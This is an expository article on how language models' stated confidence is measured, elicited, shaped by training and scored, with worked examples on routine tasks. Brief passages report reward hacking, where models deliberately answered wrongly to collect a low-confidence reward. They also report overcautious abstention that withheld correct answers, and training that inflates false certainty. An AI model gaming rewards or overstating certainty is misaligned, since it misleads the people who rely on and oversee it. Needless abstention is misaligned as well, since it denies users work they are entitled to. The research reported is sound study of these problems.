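# Calibration of language models on routine tasks and in claims of certainty

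## What calibration means, and two ways to group a model's answers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text of its own. People use language models to answer questions, write code and do office work. Their answers are equally fluent whether right or wrong, so users have good reason to want an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if, over many answers, these estimates match how often it is right at each level of confidence. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

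Weather forecasters used the idea of calibration long before language models existed. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days to which he gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for the other probabilities he gives. Psychologists use the same test to measure how well people know the limits of their knowledge, and medical statisticians apply it to scores that predict illness. Most of the vocabulary for describing calibration in language models comes from these older fields.

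### Confidence, accuracy and the signed gap

Confidence is the probability, stated by a model or derived from it, that its answer is right or its task will succeed. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, or of tasks that succeed. A single answer can carry a confidence of 80%, but it cannot be 80% right, so any comparison of the two needs a group of answers. The simplest comparison is a subtraction:

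signed gap = mean confidence − accuracy

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) scores people's answers to quiz questions this way, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for language models. A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative gap is underconfidence. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of a person who assigns a probability of 0.8 to many statements. If only 70% of those statements turn out true, the person is overconfident by 10 points. If 95% turn out true, the person is underconfident by 15 points.

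A gap of zero over a whole set of answers is a weak result, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Take a model that states 100% on half its answers and 60% on the other half, and is right 80% of the time in both halves. Its mean confidence is 80%, its accuracy is 80%, and neither of the figures it states is correct. Calibration in the full sense therefore asks for agreement at each level of confidence separately:

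P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p the model uses

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula means that among answers with confidence p, a share p is right. In *Calibration*, a guide for medical researchers, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call agreement of the overall averages "mean calibration" and agreement at each stated probability "moderate calibration". Here, "calibration" on its own means moderate calibration, the more demanding of the two. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* uses the same definition, with different letters in the formula.

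A calibration curve plots this agreement. In the method Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, the experimenter collects many answers with their confidence figures, on questions whose correct answers are known, and sorts them into bands of similar confidence, such as 0.60 to 0.69. The experimenter then plots each band's share of right answers on the vertical axis against its mean confidence on the horizontal axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

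### What a probability means for one answer

It is odd to say that a model's answer to a particular question has an 80% chance of being right, because the answer either matches the correct one or it doesn't.

Dawid addresses the same problem for rain forecasts, and his solution also applies to language models. He prefers to treat a forecast as an estimate of the event itself, coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The alternative is to estimate a "true" probability of rain tomorrow by counting how often it rained on past days that were identical to it in every relevant respect, but he doubts that anyone could select such days in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on the selection. Under Dawid's approach, a model's 80% is an estimate of a number that will turn out to be 1 or 0, and we test it by checking how often the model was right across all the answers, on any subject,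 to which it gave 80%.

Unlike the weather, a language model can answer the same question a hundred times. The share of right answers over those repeats is a valid measure, but calibration does not require it. A model might give the same wrong answer every time, and its 80% confidence in that answer could still belong to a calibrated set.

One mistake therefore proves very little. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that a person who gives a probability of 0.7 to a statement that turns out false has not necessarily made a bad assessment, but a person who gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 are true, clearly has. A claim of certainty is the exception, because a single wrong answer contradicts a probability of 1, at least if the figure is taken literally. Michael and colleagues therefore group answers at exactly 100% separately from those between 90% and 100%. A model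 that works in whole percentages may, however, round 99.7% up to 100%, which would excuse a mistake every few hundred answers.

### A thousand routine tasks

In an invented example, a model does 1,000 routine tasks. A routine task is a familiar kind of task that the model has gotten right nearly every time in testing. For each task, the model states how likely it is to have succeeded, always as either 100% or 80%.

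| Answers | Number | Right | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence 100% | 300 | 288 | 96% | 100% | +4 points |
| Stated confidence 80% | 700 | 665 | 95% | 80% | −15 points |
| All routine tasks | 1,000 | 953 | 95.3% | 86% | −9.3 points |

The bottom row shows how well the model's confidence matches its performance on routine work. Its average predicted success rate is 86% and its actual rate is 95.3%, so it understates its reliability by 9.3 points. The top row shows how reliable the model is when it states 100% confidence. It did so 300 times and was wrong 12 times, so it overstated its reliability by 4 points, far more than rounding could explain.

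The model is underconfident overall, even though it is overconfident when it claims to be certain. This is because the 700 cautious answers outnumber the 300 certain ones and have a larger gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It would therefore be correct to call the model underconfident and still warn people not to trust it when it claims to be sure.

### Grouping by the task and grouping by the statement

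"Routine task" describes the work, so someone can apply the label before the model answers. A "certainty claim" is an answer the model gives with 100% confidence or in words that leave no room for error. In the example, 300 of the 1,000 answers carry both labels. Outside the example, models also make certainty claims on difficult tasks, so a study that collects all of a model's certainty claims will usually mix easy work with hard.

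Medical statistics makes this distinction formally. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* distinguishes the risk among people with given characteristics from the risk among people with a given prediction. The two can differ because people with different characteristics may receive the same prediction. Similarly, a language model may assign 80% confidence to answers about arithmetic, law and football results, but be right at a different rate on each.

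A model can pass the formal test and still be poorly calibrated on particular kinds of task. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Half of its tasks are routine, and it gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 65% of them right. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal, but it is underconfident by 15 points on the routine tasks and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones. Van Calster and colleagues reserve the term "strong calibration" for predictions that are correct for every combination of characteristics, and they regard it as a utopian goal.

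Psychologists encountered this problem some decades ago. Studies that started from the objective probability of an event and asked what probability people gave it generally found underconfidence, while studies that started from the probability people stated and asked how often they were right generally found overconfidence. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by using both methods, so the two lines of research could disagree without having studied different kinds of people.

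Grouping by task also produces the best-known pattern in the field, the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues report 16 experiments or parts of experiments with two-option questions, across which the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92% while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People lowered their confidence on harder questions, but by too little. Juslin and colleagues reviewed the human data and concluded that much of the effect is a statistical artefact, and that the effect nearly vanishes after correcting for two of the artefact's sources. The name is still useful for the pattern, whatever its cause. Michael and colleagues report the same pattern in language models.

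Dawid's work suggests that neither way of grouping is more legitimate than the other. He considers an observer who picks a set of days and compares the average forecast on those days with the share on which it rained. The observer may choose the days by almost any rule, including one based on the forecast itself, as long as the decision to include a day uses only what was known beforehand. He proves that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must expect to pass every such test, though he remarks that forecasters seldom do. The type of task and the stated confidence are both known before anyone marks the answer, so grouping by either one meets this condition.

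The rule forbids selecting answers by whether they were right. If an observer collects only wrong answers, their accuracy is zero, and the model will look overconfident at any stated confidence above zero. Similarly, a researcher who calls a task "routine" because the model got it right will make the model look underconfident. It is safer to establish the success rate on one batch of tasks of a given kind and measure the gap between confidence and accuracy on another batch of the same kind.

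### Why calibration is neither accuracy nor discrimination

A calibrated model isn't necessarily a good one. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% as its confidence is calibrated, but useless for most purposes. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day, and who will be well calibrated without using any information about the current weather.

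If the model used the same trick on the thousand routine tasks, it would report 95.3% confidence on every one. Its signed gap would be zero, and the one point on its curve would lie on the diagonal. But it would still make the same 47 mistakes, and its confidence would no longer help identify them. The model would lack discrimination. A model discriminates well if its confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, whatever its average level.

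The original model, which states two confidence levels, is hardly better in this respect. It is only one percentage point more accurate when it states 100% confidence than when it states 80%. Lichtenstein and colleagues observed something similar in people, who act as though they can make much finer distinctions between degrees of uncertainty than they actually can.

A model can also discriminate well without being calibrated. If it gives 40% confidence to every right answer and 30% to every wrong one, it separates the two perfectly, but both figures are badly off. Van Calster and colleagues describe a real case involving two scores for the ten-year risk of heart and circulatory disease, which other researchers had tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. On the usual measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.771 and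 0.776. The score with the higher value overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20% predicted risk, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the calibrated score.

Because the two qualities are separate, a study can reveal a great deal about one and very little about the other. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six recent language models that misjudged an author's age, tested whether each model's stated confidence was related to its being right. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. The models' average confidence still differed widely and consistently, so a confidence figure mainly indicated which model had produced it. One narrow task is weak evidence for a general verdict, but on this task, adjusting the average level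 would not have helped a user.

Calibration also depends on both the model and the set of questions. Van Calster and colleagues note that a risk score developed where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk where it is rare. Similarly, the model that always gives 95.3% as its confidence would be overconfident by about 35 percentage points on harder tasks that it gets right 60% of the time.

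### What each error costs

Underconfidence leads users to check answers needlessly, and overconfidence leads them to accept mistakes unchecked. Suppose a user accepts every answer in the example that comes with 100% confidence and checks the other 700 by hand. Given the stated confidence of 80%, the user expects to find 140 mistakes among those 700 but finds only 35. The other 665 checks find no mistakes. The user also misses 12 mistakes among the answers marked as certain.

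Which of these is worse depends on the work. If a check takes a few seconds and a mistake means a wrong payment, the 12 matter far more than the 665. If each check takes a specialist an hour and a mistake is easy to reverse, the 665 may matter more. A user who knows the calibration curve can correct for part of the problem by reading this model's 80% as 95%. Dawid mentions this kind of adjustment as a common suggestion for poorly calibrated forecasters. The 12 are harder to deal with. Reading 100% as 96% gives a fairer idea of the risk, but all 300 answers carry the same figure, so the user can find the wrong ones only by checking.

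## How a confidence figure is obtained from a language model, and how training changes it

The model in the invented example stated a confidence with every answer. Real models usually give only the answer, so anyone drawing a calibration curve must first choose a way to get the confidence figures. Researchers call this step elicitation. The five common methods can give very different figures for the same answer.

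### Reading the probability of the answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses those to pick the next token. A researcher who can see the probabilities can use them as a measure of the model's confidence without asking it how confident it is.

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. The researcher gives the model the question and the options, ends the prompt where the letter should come, and reads off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Other tokens usually take some of the probability, so the researcher divides by the total for the four letters:

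confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

If the model gives A a probability of 0.30 and the other letters 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the total is 0.50, and dividing 0.30 by that total gives a confidence in A of 60%. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) uses this normalisation. Chat models often open a reply with "Sure" or "Certainly", which leaves little probability for the four letters. Normalising can hide this, and the small probabilities it rescales may have little to do with the answer the model would go on to write.

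The probability of a free-text answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, so long answers score low merely because they are long. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.9 in both cases. Both measures can understate confidence when an answer has synonyms. If a model splits its probability between "Britain" and "the UK", each scores low even though their combined probability is high.

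The method also needs access to token probabilities, which companies often do not give. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could compute them for an open Llama model from Meta, but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### Asking the model about its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used a check that avoids the problem of long answers. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability that the model replies "yes" or "true" as its confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) calculates this confidence as P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). The figure comes from a one-word reply, however long the proposed answer is. The method still requires token probabilities, and later experiments showed that the result depends on whose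 answer the model takes it to be.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number requires only its text output, so the method works with any model. A typical prompt, from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 0 means almost no chance of being correct, 70 means moderate confidence and 100 means total certainty. A program then divides the reply by 100.

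The most common problem with the confidence figures models state is that they cluster near the top of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The model reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. The reply format also matters. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a test in which six models rated their confidence in code they had written for child-welfare prediction, once as a percentage and once as a category. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model replied "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a category.

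### Repeating the question, and reading the prose

Measuring agreement among samples also works with any model. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer as the confidence figure. If seven of ten replies agree, the confidence is 70%. Ten replies take about ten times as much computation as one, and someone must decide which replies count as the same answer. The method also assigns 100% confidence to a wrong answer if the model gives it every time.

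Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. All ten were right on 48.2% of the questions, and none was right on 36.5%. The paper reports that repeated sampling separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But this method counts how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires an answer key, so the result is a poor guide to what a user could learn from agreement among the answers alone.

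The last method infers confidence from the answer's ordinary wording. A person, or more often a second language model, reads the answer and classes "it is in the blue box" as certain and "it might be in the blue box" as uncertain. Of the five methods, this one is closest to what users see. But it yields categories, and turning "probably" into a percentage requires a further assumption.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared answer formats on one small model, Qwen3-4B. They used 300 short stories whose evidence left the question open, for example by ruling out only one of three boxes. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these stories when it answered in a sentence, in 27% when it had the option of "I don't know", and in 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5. The 80% may exaggerate how bad numeric scores are, because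 the model gave only the score, and a 5 could also mean it was certain that the story left the matter open.

### When the model writes out its reasoning first

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, which changes what the token probabilities measure. The figure is then the probability of the answer given both the question and the written reasoning, rather than the question alone. If the reasoning ends with "so the length is 3 inches", the model will almost certainly answer "3", whether or not that is correct.

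Welch and colleagues call this "implicit answer conditioning". In their example, the correct length was 2 inches, but the probability of "3" rose as the reasoning approached that answer. They tested models that take both images and text, using four datasets. Reasoning usually improved accuracy, but token probabilities became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The length of the reasoning does not explain this, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average. Agreement among samples remained a useful measure of confidence and often became a better one, probably because each sample contains fresh reasoning, so doubt about the reasoning can still lead to a different answer.

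Evidence from text-only models fits this account. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between accuracy and the model's confidence in its final-answer tokens. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) leaves those tokens out of its confidence measure because they mostly repeat a conclusion the model has already reached.

Reading the probability a little earlier doesn't help much, because the answer has often settled by then. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) traces how likely the final answer is after each sentence of reasoning, and finds that this probability tends to jump at a single sentence. Gemma 4 26B often reached that point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

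### The same answer under different procedures

The text before an answer affects the answer's token probability even when the model does no reasoning. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, 20 combinations in all. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability.

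Mean token confidence was 14.9% when the answer followed the bare question and 73.2% when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The answers were the same in both cases, so accuracy was too. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. A researcher could therefore honestly report either underconfidence or overconfidence for most of these models, depending on which prompt they used.

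The low figure probably reflects style as much as doubt. A chat model given only a question may be about to answer in a full sentence, which makes a bare two-word answer an unlikely output. Consistent with this, an instruction to reply with only a short guess accounted for most of the change in how well the token score compared with the stated confidence.

The chance that a right answer had higher token confidence than a wrong one also depended on the context, rising from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt. For stated probabilities, the chance was 0.702 in both cases, so the better method for ranking answers depended on the prompt.

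Stated confidence also had weaknesses when Kim and Kang supplied the answer. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings of the answer, the dataset's main spelling got 11.4 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, though both were right. A right answer got only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer generated by another model, and in 46% of pairs the two answers got the same confidence.

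These results come from short factual questions and mostly small models. The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but it was much smaller on average when the models chose a letter from a list. A calibration figure describes a model tested with a particular procedure, so figures from different procedures are not directly comparable.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Miscalibration raises this loss. If a model gives 90% to a continuation that appears 70% of the time, its average loss on that choice between two outcomes is about 0.76. Giving 70% instead would reduce the loss to 0.61.

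Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the point more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. If those texts are more or less common in the training data than the model's probabilities imply, multiplying their probabilities by some common factor other than 1 will lower the loss. A model trained to a minimum of the loss should therefore have little error of this kind. They point out that this covers only one threshold and is weaker than calibration at every level of confidence.

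Post-training then turns the pretrained model, or base model, into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies (instruction tuning). They often also use reinforcement learning, which gives each of the model's replies a reward and makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The rewards often come from a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report gave an early example of the effect, with calibration curves for multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model's curve lay close to the diagonal, and the later version's curve was farther from it.

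Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2022 in a model trained on human feedback, and found that dividing the model's scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities largely removed it. This correction turns a probability of 99% on one of two options into about 86%. The same divisor worked on several tests, so training seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. They called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that the correction could not undo.

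A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence figures ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Those models are now old, and Kim and Kang's results suggest that the result of such a comparison can depend on the prompt.

### Instruction tuning and the chat format

The early comparisons changed two things at once. An assistant has had extra training, and it also receives its input in a chat format, with marked turns for the user and the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They ran six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested each model in its base version, in its instruction-tuned version with a plain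 prompt, and in that same version with the chat format. The averages across the six, worked out from their results, were these:

| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across bands of confidence, so lower is better. Instruction tuning accounts for 13.1 points of the 15.8-point increase in error, and the chat format accounts for the other 2.7.

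Those figures came from token probabilities. The tuned models were also worse than the base models when the researchers asked them to judge an answer true or false, to state a percentage, or to choose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The separate effect of the chat format was less consistent in these tests. In the true-or-false check, it reduced the error for three of the six models.

In the next experiment, the researchers placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn, and asked for the model's confidence in it. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 15.8 points on the true-or-false check, 18.1 points for stated percentages and 26.8 points for phrases. The paper's headline figure of up to 26% refers to the phrases.

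Individual models varied widely around these averages. With phrases, the difference was 46.1 points for Qwen3 30B and 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on the three measures. The pattern also held on grade-school mathematics, on questions built around common misconceptions, and on MMLU without the options.

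Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the better-known tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. The main test is somewhat artificial because the researchers put all four options into the assistant's turn one after another, including three that were wrong and that the model might never have chosen. Only one option is correct, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. Their average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

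The proposed remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking about it. This lowered the calibration error on MMLU by between 9.8 and 26.1 points on average. But three-quarters of the answers in that test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. On routine tasks where a model's confidence is already lower than its accuracy, the same change could widen the gap.

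Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite training as a possible cause. Leng and others reported in 2025 that the reward models used in reinforcement learning often give higher scores to confident-sounding replies, whether or not they are correct.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues identify another cause in the tests that developers want their models to do well on. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right, even 1%, therefore scores higher on average by answering than by abstaining.

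A penalty for mistakes changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, for some t between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, the score is positive when p exceeds t and negative when p is below t. Abstaining earns zero, so the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold in their instructions, so that one model can adapt to all of them.

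They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". This gives models an incentive to guess, but the argument doesn't measure how much overconfidence that incentive causes. It also bears more directly on guessing than on stated confidence, because a model that answers every question and adds "I'm 20% sure" loses no points under right-or-wrong grading. False certainty requires a further step, such as a grader or reward model that gives higher scores to answers without the caveat.

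Zong and colleagues stated the payoffs in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Under these payoffs, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% likely to be right. When the prompt also asked for a confidence figure and for truthfulness, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of questions about obscure facts, down from 97% with none of these instructions. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. The prompt therefore helped, but a calibrated model that followed the payoffs would have got fewer than 30% of its answers wrong.

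### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods. TruthRL deducts 1 point for each mistake, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each size of penalty. With both methods, each model learns only one threshold. A model trained for a 90% threshold would withhold an answer that is 85% likely to be right, even if the user would want it.

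*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the need to pick a threshold by averaging over all of them. Multiply the scores above by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model that states confidence c answers at every threshold up to c. Averaging over thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. With z equal to 1 for right and 0 for wrong, both cases fit one formula:

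reward = z − (c − z)²

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward in a method called RLCR. The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, c. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is highest at c = q, where it equals q². The model therefore has an incentive both to state its true chance of being right and to raise that chance.

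Not every rule that rewards honest probabilities has the second property. Damani and colleagues tried a logarithmic penalty on a toy task in which the model could seldom be right. The model soon learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. With the squared penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and the calibration error was 2 points.

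Results on harder material are more mixed. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before any such training, three reasoning models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR reduced its calibration error, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, while mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

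Reinforcement learning strengthens replies that the model has tried and that scored well, so it can hardly teach a model to state 30% confidence if the model almost never does so. Wang and colleagues therefore train the model on examples first. They sample 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right responses get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. They use equal numbers of examples at each target value. Across 16 tests and five reinforcement-learning methods, this improved calibration and discrimination while accuracy stayed about the same.

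Cacioli ran into a similar problem by accident. The preregistered plan was to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers were right, using only questions where its most common answer was correct, so nearly all the training examples carried high confidence. Discrimination fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points. When Cacioli included the other questions in training, discrimination rose to 0.774, but accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. This second result was not preregistered and needs replication.

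### Possible sources of excess caution

Most of the evidence on training is about overconfidence. Much less of it explains why a model would state too little confidence.

Permission to abstain can make a model too cautious. When Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. The Llama model answered 0.2%. The prompt didn't specify how uncertain a model should be before abstaining. These results concern whether models answer questions about obscure facts, so they don't show that the same models would state low confidence figures on familiar work.

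Rewards for calibration could also overshoot. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests reward rules ranging from those that favour overconfidence to those that favour underconfidence, so a developer could in principle train in either error. It also finds that under some rules, models abstained because this was an easy way to be wrong on purpose and collect the reward for low confidence, which has little to do with caution.

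Cacioli's retrained model is a more direct example because it made both errors. Almost all its confidence figures were 95% or 5%. Its answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 18 points. Its answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so it was underconfident by about 17 points.

None of these experiments used tasks that the model gets right nearly every time, so they don't show that training causes underconfidence on routine work. The bunching that Wang and colleagues describe may be a more plausible explanation. A model that states about 90% confidence on every task will understate its reliability on routine work, like the model in the earlier example that always stated 80%.

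## How calibration is scored

Researchers usually summarize how well confidence matches accuracy in one number so that they can rank models. Five such scores are common, and on the thousand routine tasks they range from −0.093 to infinity. Researchers usually write them as decimals, with 0.01 equal to one percentage point.

### The signed gap and expected calibration error

The signed gap for the example is −0.093. It shows which way the model errs on average and doesn't depend on how answers are grouped, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. The answers given at 80% confidence contribute 0.7 × −0.15 = −0.105, and the certain ones contribute 0.3 × 0.04 = +0.012, which moves the total closer to zero. The score would have improved if more of the certain answers had been wrong, and the gap would have been exactly zero if only 65% of them had been right.

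Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation by dropping the signs. It is the average absolute gap across bins, or bands of similar confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

In the example, this gives 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.117. The false certainty claims contribute only 0.012, about a tenth. The score also doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident, because it uses absolute gaps. A model that was overconfident by 11.7 points on every answer would get the same score.

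### Proper scoring rules, and why ECE is not one

The uninformative model that states 95.3% on every routine task has an ECE of zero. Scores that don't have this flaw help explain what is wrong with ECE here.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other figure does worse, which is the sense Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, use for the losses in their work. Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right and the penalty is the plain distance between its confidence and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Stating 95% costs 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 on average, while stating 100% costs only 0.05. The rule therefore rewards false certainty. Squaring the distance removes this incentive, as in the RLCR reward. With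 true chance q and stated confidence c, the expected penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is smallest at c = q.

ECE has no such property because it compares averages within groups, and the model's own figures determine the groups. The earlier model does equal numbers of routine and hard tasks, and is right on 95% of the routine ones and 65% of the hard ones. Its ECE is zero whether it states 80% for every task or 95% for routine tasks and 65% for hard ones, though the second set of figures is far more useful. The average squared penalty is lower for the second set, at 0.1375 compared with 0.160.

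With a limited number of answers, honest forecasts can get a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than a constant forecast. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider events with true probabilities anywhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an ECE close to zero. A forecaster who states each true probability never repeats a figure, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome, either 0 or 1, and is off by at least a third. This extreme case uses no bins, but they note that binned versions of ECE aren't truthful either.

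They also prove that replacing all of a model's figures with their average never worsens ECE or the other calibration measures they examined. On the thousand tasks, a constant 86% would lower ECE from 0.117 to 0.093. Their own measure splits the answers at a randomly placed boundary, squares the total error on each side, and averages over all possible boundaries. In expectation, no forecast scores better on this measure than the true probabilities. Giving the average accuracy for every answer still scores nearly as well, as it must on any measure of calibration alone.

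### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared penalty, with z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = mean of (c − z)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, the 12 wrong answers given at 100% add 1 each, and the right ones add nothing. At 80%, the 665 right answers add 0.04 each and the 35 wrong ones add 0.64 each. The total is 12 + 26.6 + 22.4 = 61, and dividing it by the number of answers gives a Brier score of 0.061.

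*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) points out that the score does not measure calibration alone. When every answer in a group carries the same confidence, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, here 0.3 × 0.04² + 0.7 × 0.15² = 0.0162. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is only 0.00002 here because the groups' accuracies, 96% and 95%, are both close to the overall 95.3%. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, 0.953 × 0.047 = 0.0448. It depends only on how often the model is right.

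The resolution figure is the most damaging of the three because it shows that the model's certainty carries almost no information about which answers are right. A model that gave 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one would have a resolution of 0.0448, about two thousand times as high. Assigning 95.3% to every answer would give a much better Brier score than this model's, at 0.0448.

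Squaring also means that small gaps between confidence and accuracy barely affect the score. If the model corrected its false certainty by lowering all its claims of 100% to 96%, its Brier score would improve only from 0.0610 to 0.0605, a change that few readers of a results table would notice.

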